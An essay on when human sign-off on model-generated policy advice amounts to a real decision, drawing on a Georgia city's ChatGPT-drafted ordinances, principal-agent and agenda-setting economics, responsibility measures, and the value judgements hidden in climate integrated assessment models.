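# When Human Approval of a Model's Recommendation Is Really the Model's Policy

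## Advisory models and the people who approve their recommendations

Governments often decide policy on the advice of a computer model. In this section, the adviser is the model that recommends a policy, and the reviewer is the person or body with the formal power to approve, change or reject the recommendation. Since the 1970s the adviser has often been an integrated assessment model (IAM), which combines economic, energy and environmental equations to compare policies. In the last few years it has increasingly been a language model, an AI system trained on text that answers questions and drafts documents. The approved policy is formally the reviewer's decision. Whether it was the reviewer's decision in any stronger sense depends on what the reviewer checked and what would have happened if the recommendation had been bad.

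### Kingsland, Georgia

One unusually well-documented case is Kingsland, Georgia, a US city of about 20,000 people. In autumn 2026, the journalist Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 public records requests to US local governments, asking for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Some refused, and a handful sent screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, who runs the administration under an elected council, sent his entire ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions. Hsieh's findings, published in Transformer as *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), make it possible to follow a law from the prompt to the vote.

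Spell had heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He found regulations that DeKalb County, a much larger Georgia county, had proposed. On December 23, 2025, he gave them to ChatGPT with the instruction "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute, and it wrote and edited most of the final text, including the preamble, the water and noise standards and the rules for testing generators. *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026), a French account of the investigation, reports that Spell accepted the chatbot's suggestions within minutes and added no wording of his own.

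News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) lists the specific choices in the ordinance: a special permit for major data centres, a 500-foot distance from residential zoning (300 in some cases), closed-loop cooling, and separate noise limits for day and night. Some of these probably came from the DeKalb text. WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026) describes a later DeKalb draft with similar size classes, a special permit for the larger facilities, and a residential buffer that was 500 feet until a June revision. DeKalb County (2025) had written its rules to protect the health and welfare of its own residents. Its commission argued over them for about a year and then rejected them unanimously.

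Kingsland's council took less than three months to pass the ordinance, voting 3-0 on March 9, 2026, with one member absent. "I don't know who put it together, but that's really good work," one member said before the vote. The member seems not to have known who wrote it. According to *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), AI Governance Institute's summary of the investigation, nobody told the council before its votes that AI had written the texts, and the city had no documented policy on using AI.

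The faults came out later. The ordinance confined large data centres to light and "heavy industrial" zones, but Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reported that Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone. The phrase may be left over from the DeKalb draft that WABE describes, which refers to heavy industrial districts. The text also gave the city manager, who had handled the draft, the power to waive the closed-loop cooling requirement. And the city had held no public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions. That failure was the city's own, regardless of who drafted the text, though Spell maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary.

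Eleven days after the vote, a businessman asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park open to data centres. In April, at a meeting with a local river conservation group, Spell learned of the missing hearing. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law." By early May the city had published a notice in which he apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight", and the council was due to consider a 90-day suspension. The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) reported that the rezoning request had been withdrawn after objections, including a plea from the commander of a nearby naval submarine base. The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026).

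Spell says that he and his staff review every ordinance, that ChatGPT is "not running the city", and that the city uses a document it produces without edits if the document meets the city's needs. This is a fair point, though a limited one. A good draft should need no changes, so a lack of edits doesn't prove that nobody read it.

Other sessions make the defence harder to accept. In October 2025 Spell asked ChatGPT for an ordinance on backflow, the reverse flow of water through a plumbing connection. ChatGPT offered to expand its draft into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution setting fees, then to write a staff guide. Spell said yes each time, and the session lasted about three minutes. Two weeks later the city approved the package almost as written. The city's water superintendent told Hsieh that a $25 annual registration fee in the package should have been a one-time charge, and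 he did not recognise another of the fees. When Hsieh asked Spell what certain terms in a different resolution referred to, he replied, in Guillaud's paraphrase, that one would have to ask GPT where they came from, which seems to leave nobody able to account for them.

### Nominal and substantive review

Review is nominal when the reviewer would have approved a materially different or flawed recommendation just as readily. It is substantive when the result depends on whether the recommendation meets the reviewer's own standards of fact and value. Both definitions depend on what the reviewer would have done with a different recommendation, so neither the time spent nor the number of edits determines which kind of review took place. A committee that would have passed anything reviews nominally even if it sits for a month, and a quick reader who would have caught the missing zone reviews substantively.

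The Kingsland evidence is very direct on the heavy industrial zone, where the council received a flawed text and passed it with praise. It is much weaker on the broader aim, because the members may well have wanted limits on data centres and might have rejected a draft that had none. The same vote can be substantive about one choice and nominal about another, so it makes more sense to ask whether the council really decided each choice than whether it really decided the whole document.

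A policy is model-made when a person approved it but no reviewer examined the model's choices that determined its content. The backflow fees look like a clear example. The 500-foot distance is less clear, since DeKalb's planners may have chosen it and ChatGPT just copied it.

Councils were voting for staff drafts they had barely read long before AI. But when a member of staff writes the draft, the council can ask whoever chose the fee why they chose it. In Kingsland, the council relied on the manager and the manager relied on ChatGPT, and for some provisions nobody in that chain could give a reason.

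### What an integrated assessment model does

Language models have advised governments for only a few years, so there is little record of how approvals of their advice turned out. Integrated assessment models (IAMs) have a much longer record, starting with energy policy and later including acid rain and climate.

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a set of equations in which the result of one is used in the next. Its inputs include population, economic growth, the cost of technologies and the response of temperature to carbon dioxide. A parameter is a number the modeller sets before a run, such as the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. A scenario is a consistent account of how the future might go, written as a series of values over time for things like income, energy use and emissions. It depends on its assumptions and is not a forecast.

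Climate IAMs come in two main kinds. Cost-benefit models weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage that the cuts avoid. The best known is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus developed in the early 1990s. DICE treats the world as a single economy:

1. Capital, labour and technology produce output, and output produces emissions.
2. Emissions raise the concentration of carbon dioxide, which raises the temperature.
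3. Warming destroys a share of output, and cutting emissions costs another share.
4. The program searches for the path of emission cuts and saving that gives the greatest total welfare over time, after a discount rate has scaled down the welfare of later years.

The results include a recommended path of cuts and a social cost of carbon, which is the estimated money value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. FUND and PAGE are similar models with more detail. FUND divides damage by sector and region, and PAGE runs many times with parameters drawn from ranges. Analysts have mostly used these two to value the damage along a given emissions path.

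In the third step of DICE, a single setting can greatly change the result. In the 2016 version, the share of output lost is 0.00236 × T², where T is warming in degrees Celsius. Three degrees of warming reduces output by about 2.1%, and six degrees by about 8.5%. Replacing the square with a cube, and rescaling the formula to keep the loss at three degrees the same, doubles the loss at six degrees to 17%. Nobody has observed a world economy six degrees warmer, so we can't determine the exponent from past data. Sensitivity analysis means changing inputs like this, one or several at a time, to see how much the result changes. If the reviewer receives only the final figure, the exponent is a hidden parameter, meaning that it affects the result but nobody has shown it to the reviewer as a choice.

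Detailed process models, such as GCAM, IMAGE, MESSAGE and REMIND, represent power stations, vehicles, fuels and land use. Most of their policy runs leave out the monetary cost of climate damage. The analyst sets a target, such as a cap on total emissions, and the model calculates a low-cost way to meet it. The resulting scenario shows how much coal, solar power or forest each region has in each decade. The 2022 report on mitigation by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, sorted 1,202 such scenarios by the warming they led to.

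A cost-benefit model gives advice on how far to cut emissions, and it contains judgements about what the goal should be. In a process model the goal is explicit, but choices about how to reach it are easy to miss, because an assumption about a technology's future price can determine whether the scenario includes much of it.

### From a question to a signature

People make choices at each of the several steps between the model and the approved policy. The US government's work on the social cost of carbon in 2009 and 2010 is a convenient example because the interagency group responsible published its method.

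1. **Question.** The group asked how much damage an extra tonne of carbon dioxide does. In 2009 the British government had moved away from that question and asked what carbon price would fit its emissions targets. The two questions call for different models and can give quite different prices.
2. **Model.** The group chose DICE, FUND and PAGE and weighted them equally. It set common inputs for economic growth, emissions, climate sensitivity and discounting, and left the models' other features as their developers had them.
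3. **Runs.** Three models, five scenarios and three discount rates gave 45 sets of results, each with 10,000 random draws.
4. **Summary.** The group reduced these to four figures for each year. The central one for 2010 was about $21 a tonne.
5. **Briefing.** Agency staff multiply such a figure by the tonnes that a proposed rule would save, add the other benefits and subtract the costs. They set out the totals for a few alternatives, and those alternatives are the menu, the set of options put before the reviewer.
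6. **Signature.** The official with the legal power approves one of them.

The official who signs at the end sees the briefing and perhaps the summary, but the review may still be substantive. The working group also consisted of officials, who debated the discount rates and explained their choice in public. Someone who signs later need not repeat a check that accountable colleagues have already made. By contrast, the group adopted the developers' damage equations largely as they stood. Finding out whether anyone reviewed a choice therefore requires examining every step from the model to the signature, because the signature alone is very little evidence.

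In Kingsland the process was much shorter. Spell put the question in a dozen words, ChatGPT turned it directly into legal text, and the council received the text without any description of the alternatives.

### How far the precedent reaches

IAMs are a useful precedent for AI advice because in both cases an official receives a finished answer from a system that he or she could not rebuild, with value judgements mixed in among technical settings. Decades of published model versions also let later analysts work out which settings drove the results and whether officials had looked at them. In other ways the two are less alike. Anyone with the skill can open DICE, change the exponent and run it again. No line of ChatGPT's code contains a $25 fee, and asking for its reasons produces more text that may not reflect how the figure arose. People still have to turn an IAM's numbers into rules, while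 a language model can supply the rule itself. A chatbot can also expand the task. Guillaud notes that from April 2025 ChatGPT ended more than half of its replies to Spell by proposing a concrete next step. Running an IAM has also usually taken a team of specialists, whereas Spell did his drafting on a free account.

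## When an approver controls the outcome

The right to approve a policy, influence over its content and authorship of its text often belong to different parties. A constitutional monarch who signs every bill parliament sends has the right to approve but almost no influence. When a finance minister dictates the terms of a tax law, a legal drafter writes the text but the minister decides what it contains. A consultant who cuts twenty possible prison sites to a shortlist of three has settled most of the question, even if they write none of the final order and have no vote on it. In Kingsland, the council had the right to approve and ChatGPT wrote most of the text, while DeKalb's planners, ChatGPT and the city manager all had some influence over the content.

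Authorship is the easiest of these to see and probably matters least. If a council knows what it wants and checks that the draft matches, it makes little difference whether a person or a model wrote the draft.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI systems, separates formal authority from effective influence in the same way. It treats approval as substantive only if the reviewer can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. A reviewer who can do all of this may still sign without reading, and sometimes that is sensible.

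### Approving without reading

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) defined formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. They had companies in mind, where shareholders have limited control over the board and top executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

In their model, a principal (here the reviewer) can carry out one project or none, and an agent (the adviser) looks into the candidates and recommends one. Neither knows at first what any project is worth. The reviewer finds out with probability E, which rises with her effort, and the adviser finds out with probability e. A reviewer who knows the payoffs picks her own favourite, whatever the recommendation. If only the adviser knows them, which happens with probability (1 − E)e, the reviewer approves the recommendation and the adviser has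 real authority.

If a reviewer fully understands one file in ten (E = 0.1) and an adviser fully understands nine in ten (e = 0.9), the reviewer decides 10% of cases and the adviser decides 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. In the other 9%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The reviewer signs every project that goes ahead but chooses only about one in nine of them.

Approving projects she hasn't studied can benefit her, so it isn't necessarily laziness. Suppose her best project is worth 100 to her, and the adviser's favourite is worth 60 to her on average because their interests only partly coincide. If she refused everything she hadn't studied, she would get 0.1 × 100 = 10 per decision. Approving the adviser's choice in the other cases adds 0.81 × 60 = 48.6. Picking a project at random wouldn't help her because, under the model's assumptions, at least one candidate is bad enough to make a random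 pick worse than doing nothing.

This result also assumes that the adviser's favourite is never worse for the reviewer than doing nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one of the serious candidates would harm her. She can then refuse to sign until the adviser has shown her that the proposal isn't the harmful one. That works only if the information is "hard", meaning that she can verify it. If it is "soft", meaning that she has only the adviser's suggestion, she has to judge by the average proposal. If 60% of proposals are worth 100 to her and 40% are worth −200, the average is −20 and she should sign nothing unread. If the bad ones are worth −150, she breaks even. So an uninformed reviewer gains by approving unread when the average proposal is better than doing nothing and the effort of checking would outweigh the losses it prevented.

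The reviewer gains less by checking when the adviser is better. In the first example, a file she leaves to the adviser is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 to her on average, and one she masters is worth 100, so mastering it gains her 46. If the adviser's favourite were worth 90 to her, the gain would be only 19. An adviser can therefore acquire real authority just by being good. But a reviewer who has stopped checking for this reason may not notice if the adviser gets worse.

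Overload and urgency also shift real authority to the adviser. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document usually have to accept it, because they have left themselves no time to do otherwise. Having several superiors has a similar effect, since each gets only a share of the benefit of intervening. A council member who spends an evening reading an ordinance does all of that work but shares the benefit with others.

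Part of the case for light supervision doesn't apply to software. A human subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him puts less work into finding good projects, so the boss can gain by intervening less. A chatbot has no career to advance by getting its recommendations approved, and a reviewer's close reading doesn't make its next draft worse.

### Approving with full information

Better information does not give a reviewer control of the outcome if she can only say yes or no. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied voters who know everything relevant and can still end up with a budget far from the one they want.

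In Romer and Rosenthal's model, an agenda setter, such as a school board, proposes a level of spending, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law fixes in advance, called the status quo. Each voter has an ideal level and likes a budget less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. The setter wants the largest budget that will pass.

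Suppose a single reviewer's ideal spending level is 4 and she dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the status quo is 0, it is 4 away from her ideal, so she will accept anything up to 8, which is also 4 away. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes.) A setter who knows this proposes 8, and it passes. If the status quo is 3, only proposals from 3 to 5 pass, so the most the setter can get is 5. If the status quo is already 4 or more, no increase can pass.

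With a status quo of 0, the reviewer approved twice what she wanted, even though she understood the proposal perfectly and was free to reject it. Her veto protected her only from outcomes worse than the status quo.

Oddly, a reviewer can therefore gain by giving up some of her power to approve. If the setter may spend 3 without asking, the status quo becomes 3 and the final budget is 5. If every dollar needs her consent, the status quo is 0 and the budget is 8. Romer and Rosenthal used this to argue that zero-base budgeting, which makes agencies justify their whole budget from scratch, could increase spending on programmes that nobody is willing to eliminate.

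They also imagined a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on how bad the old one is. In the take-it-or-leave-it vote it does, because voters will accept a more expensive replacement when the old bridge is worse. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a new one that is more expensive than any of them would like.

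Oregon's school districts offered a possible test. They could raise a certain amount each year without a vote, based on what they had spent in 1916 and growing by 6% a year. For many districts the amount was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, districts with a low base would end up spending more, since a "no" vote there threatened the whole budget. Their 1978 paper did not yet have results. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reported that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda, though the limits of those circumstances were still unclear.

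Real reviewers can often amend a proposal, and a reviewer who can cross out 8 and write 4 doesn't have to accept or reject it as written. But she has to know what to write. It is much easier to change a number than to change the zoning logic of an ordinance the night before a vote, and a reviewer without the time or skill to make the change has in practice only a veto. The proposer can depart furthest from what she wants and still get her approval when there is also no other draft and a deadline is close, because rejecting the proposal would then leave her with a poor outcome.

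### Defaults in the proposer's place

Romer and Rosenthal gave their setter a motive, though they allowed that a school superintendent may sincerely believe that more spending is good for the community. The motive doesn't affect the vote, because voters only compare the proposal with the status quo. They prefer 8 to 0 whether the 8 came from an ambitious superintendent or a forgotten spreadsheet setting. An adviser can therefore have a proposer's influence without having aims of its own. A hidden parameter, such as the damage exponent in DICE, can have the same effect.

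One difference between a default and a strategist is that a fixed default doesn't adjust when the reviewer's fallback improves. When the status quo rises from 0 to 3, a setter who wants the largest possible budget lowers the proposal from 8 to 5 so that it still passes. A fixed default stays at 8, and the reviewer rejects it. A reviewer with a decent fallback can therefore resist a default more easily than a strategist's proposal.

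Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applied Aghion and Tirole's distinction to commercial language models. Park argues that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers keep the formal sign-off. The vendor's training shapes the recommendations. A customer can rewrite its prompts but can't retrain the model, so it can change the recommendation only within limits that the vendor set. Park calls the range inside those limits the behavioural feasible set.

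In the budget example, suppose the model never drafts a figure below 6, however the request is worded. A reviewer whose ideal is 4 can reject the draft and ask again as often as she likes. If her status quo is 0 and she has no other source of drafts, she will end up approving at least 6. This can happen even if nobody at the vendor ever thought about her budget.

### Measuring the reviewer's share

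Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to put a number on how much a human reviewer contributes. It is the share of the uncertainty about the final decision that remains for someone who already knows the machine's output:

human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the decision and Y is the machine's output, in this case the advice. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty left about the decision once Y is known. A share of 1 means the decision is independent of the advice, and a share of 0 means the advice completely determines it.

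Suppose an office rules on permits, and its adviser recommends "grant" half the time and "refuse" half the time. To someone who hasn't seen the advice, the decision is a coin toss, or 1 bit. If the reviewer follows 95% of the recommendations of each kind, the uncertainty left after seeing the advice is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits,

so her share is about 29%. If she follows 99%, it is about 8%. Her share is much larger than her override rate because an outsider who knows the advice still can't tell which cases she will reverse.

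Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a weapon system that identifies targets and leaves the final decision to a human operator. They assumed that the operator makes the best possible use of the machine's output. When the machine's sensitivity, its ability to tell targets from other objects, was more than double the operator's, the operator's share fell below 20%. When it was more than triple, the share was close to zero. The share was the same whether the operator had to authorise each attack or could only stop it, though the model did not include time pressure.

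The operator's share recovered when the operator and designers disagreed strongly about how bad the different mistakes were. With a machine three times as sensitive, the share rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. This matters for policy advice, where the reviewer may know much less than the adviser but still have her own values to apply.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which the predicted shares of responsibility correlated strongly with the shares people actually took and the shares they felt they had. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a very good system. They relied on the system less than they should have and took on more responsibility than was optimal.

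The measure needs a long run of similar decisions, so it can't give a figure for a single ordinance. It also counts noise as a contribution. A reviewer who rolls a twenty-sided die and reverses the recommendation whenever it lands on 1 scores the same 29%. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a measure that avoids this problem. It measures how much value the human decisions add to the information already in the AI's predictions, which is zero for the reviewer who rolls the die.

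A more serious problem is that the measure can't distinguish a reviewer who mostly copies the advice from one who independently agrees with it. A reviewer who never opens the advice and studies every application herself might still reach the same answer as the adviser 95% of the time, because both are competent and work from the same evidence. Her share would be 29%, the same as the copying reviewer's, because Douer and Meyer define the measure as the unique human contribution and so count whatever she and the adviser have in common as the adviser's. The override rate has the same weakness, since it is 5% for both reviewers.

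If both reviewers agreed with the adviser every time, their records would be identical, so no statistic that uses only the advice and the decisions could tell them apart. That would require knowing what each reviewer would have done with different advice.

### Would a different recommendation have passed?

Suppose an official is about to sign a memo that recommends a 500-foot buffer between data centres and homes. Someone secretly swaps it for one that recommends 50 feet, with the same letterhead and equally fluent reasons, and leaves the supporting studies in the file. The official considers 50 feet far too little, but she signs. She would have signed either memo, so her signature on the original would not have been a decision about the distance, even if 500 feet is exactly what she wanted.

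Another official reads the studies first and writes her own figure, 500 feet, on a card. The memo arrives with the same figure, and she signs it unchanged. The record looks the same as the first official's, a signed draft with no edits. But if someone swaps in a memo with a different figure, she compares it with her card and sends it back. Her review is therefore substantive, even though the adviser wrote every word of the memo.

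The swap is a fair test only if the new recommendation fails by the reviewer's own standards, so a memo that recommends 480 feet would show very little. She also has to be able to find the real evidence, because even a careful official might sign if the studies were forged too. And she has to be willing to approve good memos, since an official who rejects everything would also reject the 50-foot one. The figure on her card is not independent if she took it from a summary the same adviser wrote, and in that case the swap has to include the summary.

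An approver's control over the outcome is usually a matter of degree. The wider the range of recommendations she would have approved, the more of the content she has left to the proposer. The first official would have approved any recommendation. Aghion and Tirole's reviewer who insists on proof that a proposal is harmless would have approved all but the harmful ones, so she can block harmful projects but has no say in which harmless one is proposed. The fully informed reviewer with an ideal of 4 would have approved anything from 0 to 8 if her status quo were 0, but only 3 to 5 if it were 3.

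An official might correctly answer that nothing could have happened without her signature, and one existing measure of responsibility reflects this. Douer and Meyer describe a model that scores a person at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to other people's actions, that would make this person's action decisive. If only one person signs, her action is already decisive, so N is 0 and she scores the maximum of 1. The official who signs anything and the official with the card therefore both score 1. The score may explain why both are answerable for the policy, but we can't use it to tell which of them chose it.

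A different counterfactual removes the adviser. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied systems where the AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. They call a bad outcome inevitable if it would also have happened with a human deciding alone, and avoidable if it would not. This test is more useful for finding out whether the AI made a difference than whether the reviewer did. The official who signs anything might have arrived at 500 feet on her own, so removing the adviser would have changed nothing even though she didn't review the memo.

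Nobody can rerun a real approval with a different memo, so the evidence is usually indirect. Sometimes a real flaw serves the same purpose as changing the memo, as the missing heavy industrial zone did in Kingsland.

### Ministers and their officials

One objection is that ministers have always signed what their officials wrote. This is historically true, and Max Weber gave the classic explanation in *Bureaucracy* (English edition 1968). He wrote that a political master is always like a dilettante facing an expert, whether the master is a parliament, a president, a king or the voters. Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but his officials ignored them as a dilettante's passing ideas. Officials also add to their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret, and they prefer a badly informed parliament. Aghion and Tirole drew on Weber for their model.

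Nominal approval is indeed old, but that doesn't show that such approval is a decision. The figure of 0.81 is the same whether the adviser is a permanent secretary or a program, and a minister who would sign anything fails the swap test even when a person wrote the memo.

Weber also described how rulers countered their officials' expertise. They set up councils where the responsible experts submitted position papers and the other members gave reasoned opinions, so that the experts kept one another in check. Parliaments used powers of investigation to get expert knowledge of their own. Monarchs could replace an inconvenient official with one of the many waiting for promotion. Weber thought public criticism often gave a constitutional king more influence over his administration than an absolute monarch had when he heard only from his officials.

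Some of these remedies work less well on a language model. A second model can check the first, but if both learned from much the same text, they may make the same mistake. Switching vendors is easy, but threatening to switch doesn't change the model's next draft, whereas an official with a career to lose has reason to be careful. Weber also held that every bureaucratic act has, in principle, reasons that can be debated, but nobody could give reasons for some of Kingsland's provisions. A minister who works with the same department for years also learns what it tends to favor. Park describes the limits on commercial models as opaque and changing over time, which makes a model's tendencies harder to learn.

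Secrecy is in some ways less of a problem with a chatbot than with officials. A chatbot has no position to protect by hiding its work from the minister, and a saved session can show how a draft was written in more detail than most official files do. But how the vendor trained the model remains hidden, and the minister has no power to investigate that.

A minister may also reply that she controls her department without reading its papers, because she appoints its senior people, sets its direction and looks closely at a few files. This is a good reply if those things change what reaches her desk. The test then becomes whether the department would have sent the same memo if she had set a different direction. Frederick's officials apparently would have. With a language model, the reviewer can test this directly by changing the instructions and seeing whether the recommendation changes. If Park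 is right about the vendor's limits, sometimes it won't.

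## Value judgements set as model parameters

Before running DICE, the modeller has to set a few numbers that determine how much a loss a century from now matters compared with a cost today. Some of these numbers are forecasts, which events may prove wrong, and others are moral judgements that no observation could confirm or refute, but both kinds look the same in the code.

### The Ramsey rule

The usual formula for the discount rate goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s:

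r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate. The terms on the right are:

- δ (delta), the pure rate of time preference. It is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less simply because it comes later. At 0.1%, welfare a century away counts for 90% of the same welfare today. At 1.5% it counts for 23%.
- g, the yearly growth in consumption per person. This is a forecast.
- η (eta), which sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If a later generation consumes twice as much as we do, an extra dollar for them counts for half as much when η is 1 and a quarter as much when η is 2.

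In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government that called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. Nordhaus, using DICE, recommended a slow start. *Inside the integrated assessment models* (Stanton, Ackerman and Kartha) gives Stern's settings as δ = 0.1% and η = 1, with an average discount rate of 1.4%, which implies growth of about 1.3% a year. *Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2013) gives Nordhaus's settings as δ = 1.5% and η = 2, which make the discount rate 5.5% when growth is 2%.

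Suppose climate change will do $1,000 of damage in 100 years. Preventing it is worth about $249 today at Stern's rate (1,000 / 1.014¹⁰⁰) and about $5 at Nordhaus's (1,000 / 1.055¹⁰⁰). The table shows the steps from Stern's rate to Nordhaus's, changing one number at a time.

| Settings | δ | η | g | r | Value today of $1,000 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $5 |
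| Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18 |
| Stern's δ and η | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | $125 |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 |

The last doubling comes from a lower growth forecast, so even this famous moral dispute is partly about facts.

The constant 5.5% is also a simplification. According to Stanton and colleagues, the rate in the 2007 version of DICE started at 4.7% and fell slowly over the following centuries. Cai (2025) notes in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* that the 2016 version lowered η to 1.45. With δ at 1.5% and growth at 2%, that change alone would raise the $5 to about $13.

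Pindyck puts the resulting social cost of carbon at around $20 a tonne or less for Nordhaus and above $200 for Stern. The two also differed on the cost of cutting emissions, the response of temperature and the damage from warming. But Pindyck argues that each would have come close to the other's answer by using the other's inputs.

### Ethics or market returns

Stern argues that δ should be near zero because a person's date of birth is no reason to count her welfare for less. His review set δ at 0.1% instead of zero only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out before later generations exist.

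Nordhaus chose his settings to match actual returns on investments. At a 5.5% return, $5 invested today grows to about $1,000 in a century. Spending $100 today to prevent $1,000 of damage a century from now would therefore leave the future much poorer than investing the $100. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) argued that Stern's call for extreme immediate action depended decisively on the near-zero rate and the utility function he combined with it.

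The investment argument works only if somebody makes the investment and the proceeds reach the people who suffer the damage. Stanton and colleagues object that nobody has a mechanism for compensating victims several hundred years from now, and that no investment makes up for a death. Market returns also reflect what living people do with their own money, since people who don't exist yet can't trade. Using those returns to value the welfare of later generations is therefore also a moral choice, though it looks more like a measurement.

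Pindyck isn't convinced by the ethical argument either. He imagines John, who saves for the education of grandchildren not yet born, and Jane, who has the same income and spends it on sports cars, boats and expensive wine. Many people would call John more ethical, but Pindyck says that this reflects their personal values and that economics can't establish it. He calls δ a "policy parameter", one that reflects the choices of policy makers, and thinks it could be positive, zero or even negative. If he is right, a modeller who sets δ without asking makes a decision that belongs to the reviewer.

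Asking experts would still leave her with the choice, because they disagree. Cai reports a survey in which experts' preferred discount rates had a median of 2% and a standard deviation of 1.62 percentage points. At 2%, the $1,000 is worth $138 today. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's formal analysis, but he thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than they had supposed.

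### Whose losses count

A high η expresses a strong dislike of inequality, so on this measure Nordhaus's 2 is more egalitarian than Stern's 1. It lowers the value of climate policy because the forecast has future people richer than us, and a sacrifice for their sake takes from the poor to give to the rich. (If warming made them poorer than us, g would be negative and the same η would favour them.)

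The same reasoning supports large transfers from rich countries to poor ones today. Suppose one region has an income of $40,000 per person and another has $4,000. With η at 1, an extra dollar produces ten times as much welfare in the poor region, and with η at 2 it produces a hundred times as much. A program that maximises the world's total welfare will therefore put the costs of climate policy on the rich region and send money to the poor one through any channel the model contains.

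Many modellers prevent this with Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. As Stanton and colleagues describe the procedure, the modeller first runs the model with no trade or transfers between regions. The incomes and returns on capital from that run determine a weight for each region's welfare, with larger weights for richer regions. The modeller then fixes the weights and runs the model again with transfers allowed. In the example with η at 1, welfare in the rich region would get ten times the weight. A dollar then counts the same in both regions, and redistribution no longer raises the total.

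One practical reason for doing this is that an official who asks how fast to cut emissions probably doesn't want a plan to equalise world incomes, which no government would carry out. But the weights also keep the present distribution of income in place when the model calculates who should pay for emission cuts. Stanton and colleagues point out that the model then gives a dollar less weight for richer people when it compares generations, but not when it compares regions.

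Leaving regions out doesn't avoid the problem. DICE has a single world economy, so inequality between countries can't affect its answer. Even models with regions usually treat each one as uniform. Bistline, Budolfson and Francis (2020), in *Deepening transparency about value-laden assumptions in energy and environmental modelling*, found that all the leading models of the social cost of carbon implicitly spread damages within a country in proportion to income, so a poor household and a rich one would each lose, say, 3% of their income. If the poor lose a larger share, these models understate the harm.

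### Pricing the damage

The damage function turns a temperature into a loss of output. In DICE, output after warming equals output without warming multiplied by

1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

where T is warming in degrees Celsius and the modeller chooses π₁ and π₂. With the settings of the 2007 version, 2.5 degrees of warming costs 1.8% of output and six degrees costs about 10%. Weitzman later suggested adding a term with a much higher exponent, so that six degrees would destroy half of output. The extra term makes very little difference at two degrees.

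In *Calculating the Benefits of Climate Policy*, Mastrandrea traces the DICE curve to damage estimates at two temperatures, 2.5 and 6 degrees, and an assumption of no damage at zero. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit two such estimates exactly, so the fit was no evidence that damage rises with the square of temperature. Stanton and colleagues found no theoretical or empirical reason in the literature for using the square. In the model Stern used, raising the exponent to 3 increased average annual damages over 200 years by 23% of world output.

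The estimates behind the curve were largely expert judgement, and the experts disagreed. In 1994 Nordhaus published a survey of economists and natural scientists on the cost of six degrees of warming by 2090. According to Schneider and Lane's *Integrated Assessment Modeling of Global Climate Change* (2005), the natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times higher than the conventional economists'. Some later support was circular. Pindyck notes that Nordhaus cited a range of losses from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which had taken it from a survey of several IAMs.

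Pindyck also asks whether models should treat warming as reducing the level of output, as DICE does, or its growth rate. A 2% loss of output in a given year leaves the next year's growth rate unchanged. But if warming cuts growth from 2% to 1.8% a year, the economy after a century is about 18% smaller than it would have been. He cites a study of 136 countries over 50 years in which higher temperatures reduced growth.

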